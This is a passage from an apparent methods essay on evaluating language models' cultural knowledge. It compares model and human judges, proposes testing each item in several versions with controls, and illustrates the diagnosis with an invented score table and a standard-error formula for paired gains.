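In *JuICE* (2026), native speakers and two models marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 replies written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story, for example, used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate the scent with funerals. None of the ten models tested as judges found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked, and they were especially likely to miss errors of connotation and context. However, people had marked only 2.3 errors per reply, while the final collection has 7.1, all approved by native speakers. The two models that marked errors had thus caught many that people overlooked, which is a good reason to use both people and models.

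The benefit of adding a second model judge is limited because model judges often make the same errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test made of riddles from many communities, model judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. In the clock question, a model judge might mark a reply wrong for steering the user towards the tea set for another good reason, such as the father's love of tea.

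The most sensible division of labour is for models to check every scene for wording that gives the answer away and flag possible errors, while people from the culture solve a sample without the answer key. If many scenes in the sample are bad, the rest need human review too.

### Testing the same item in several versions

To find out why a model fails a well-written question, a tester can give it the same item in several versions. CultureLens, from Arif and colleagues, comes closest to this, but it has no version with cues and no scenes in which no custom applies. A fuller design for the clock item would include:

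- **No cue:** the original request for a card (draft 1).
- **Cues:** the same request with red envelopes and longevity noodles (draft 5).
- **Culture label:** the user says that the colleague is Chinese.
- **Label and norm:** the user also mentions that many Chinese people consider clocks bad presents.
- **Control:** the cues stay, but the present is a tea set, so there is nothing to warn about.
- **Direct question:** the knowledge check from *CultureForest*, with the norm and its negation.

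A few controls should also involve neighbouring cultures that don't share the custom, because Liang and colleagues found that models often assign customs to the wrong neighbour. A second set of cues for each item would allow a swap test.

The scores below are invented. They show how many of 100 items led to a relevant warning, except in the last two rows, which count needless warnings and correct pairs of direct answers.

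| Version | Model C | Model D | People from the culture | People from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Cues | 50 | 50 | 86 | 14 |
| Culture label | 88 | 54 | 91 | 19 |
| Label and norm | 96 | 94 | 98 | 95 |
| Control (needless warnings) | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct question | 93 | 57 | 97 | 28 |

The models tie at 50 on the version with cues, the only version many tests would include. Model C gains 38 points when the prompt names the culture, and its knowledge covers 93 of the norms, so it mainly has trouble inferring the culture, the first of the three steps of inferring, recalling and using. Model D gains only 4 points from the label because its knowledge covers just 57 of the norms. If each model's successes all involve norms it has learned, Model D used 88% of its knowledge when it had only cues (50 of 57), while Model C used 54% (50 of 93). Training on more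 facts about customs would help Model D but do little for Model C, which might improve if instructed to work out the user's background first.

The human scores support this diagnosis. People from the culture noticed the problem in 86 of the scenes with cues, so the cues were clear enough. If they had noticed only 55, Model C's score of 50 would be close to the best anyone could do, and the questions would be the problem. People from elsewhere noticed only 14, so the scenes gave little away to people who didn't know the culture. If they had noticed 45, we could learn almost nothing about either model's knowledge from a score of 50.

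The controls rule out over-warning, and NormViz does this by giving credit only when a model labels both images in a pair correctly. Although every prompt named the country, the best model earned credit for 25.3% of pairs, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among the three labels.

The size of each gain also needs an error margin. Because both versions use the same items, the tester can count the items that a model gets right only with the label (b) and only without it (c). Out of n items, the gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

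√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose Model C improves on 40 items and gets worse on 2. Its gain is 38 points with a standard error of about 5, so chance cannot explain it. If Model D improves on 9 items and gets worse on 5, its gain of 4 points has a standard error of nearly 4 and could easily be due to chance.

A model can answer all six versions of an item if each one starts a new conversation, but a person who has read that clocks are bad presents will remember it when the next version arrives. Each participant should therefore see only one version of any item, and different groups should see different versions so that every version gets some human answers.
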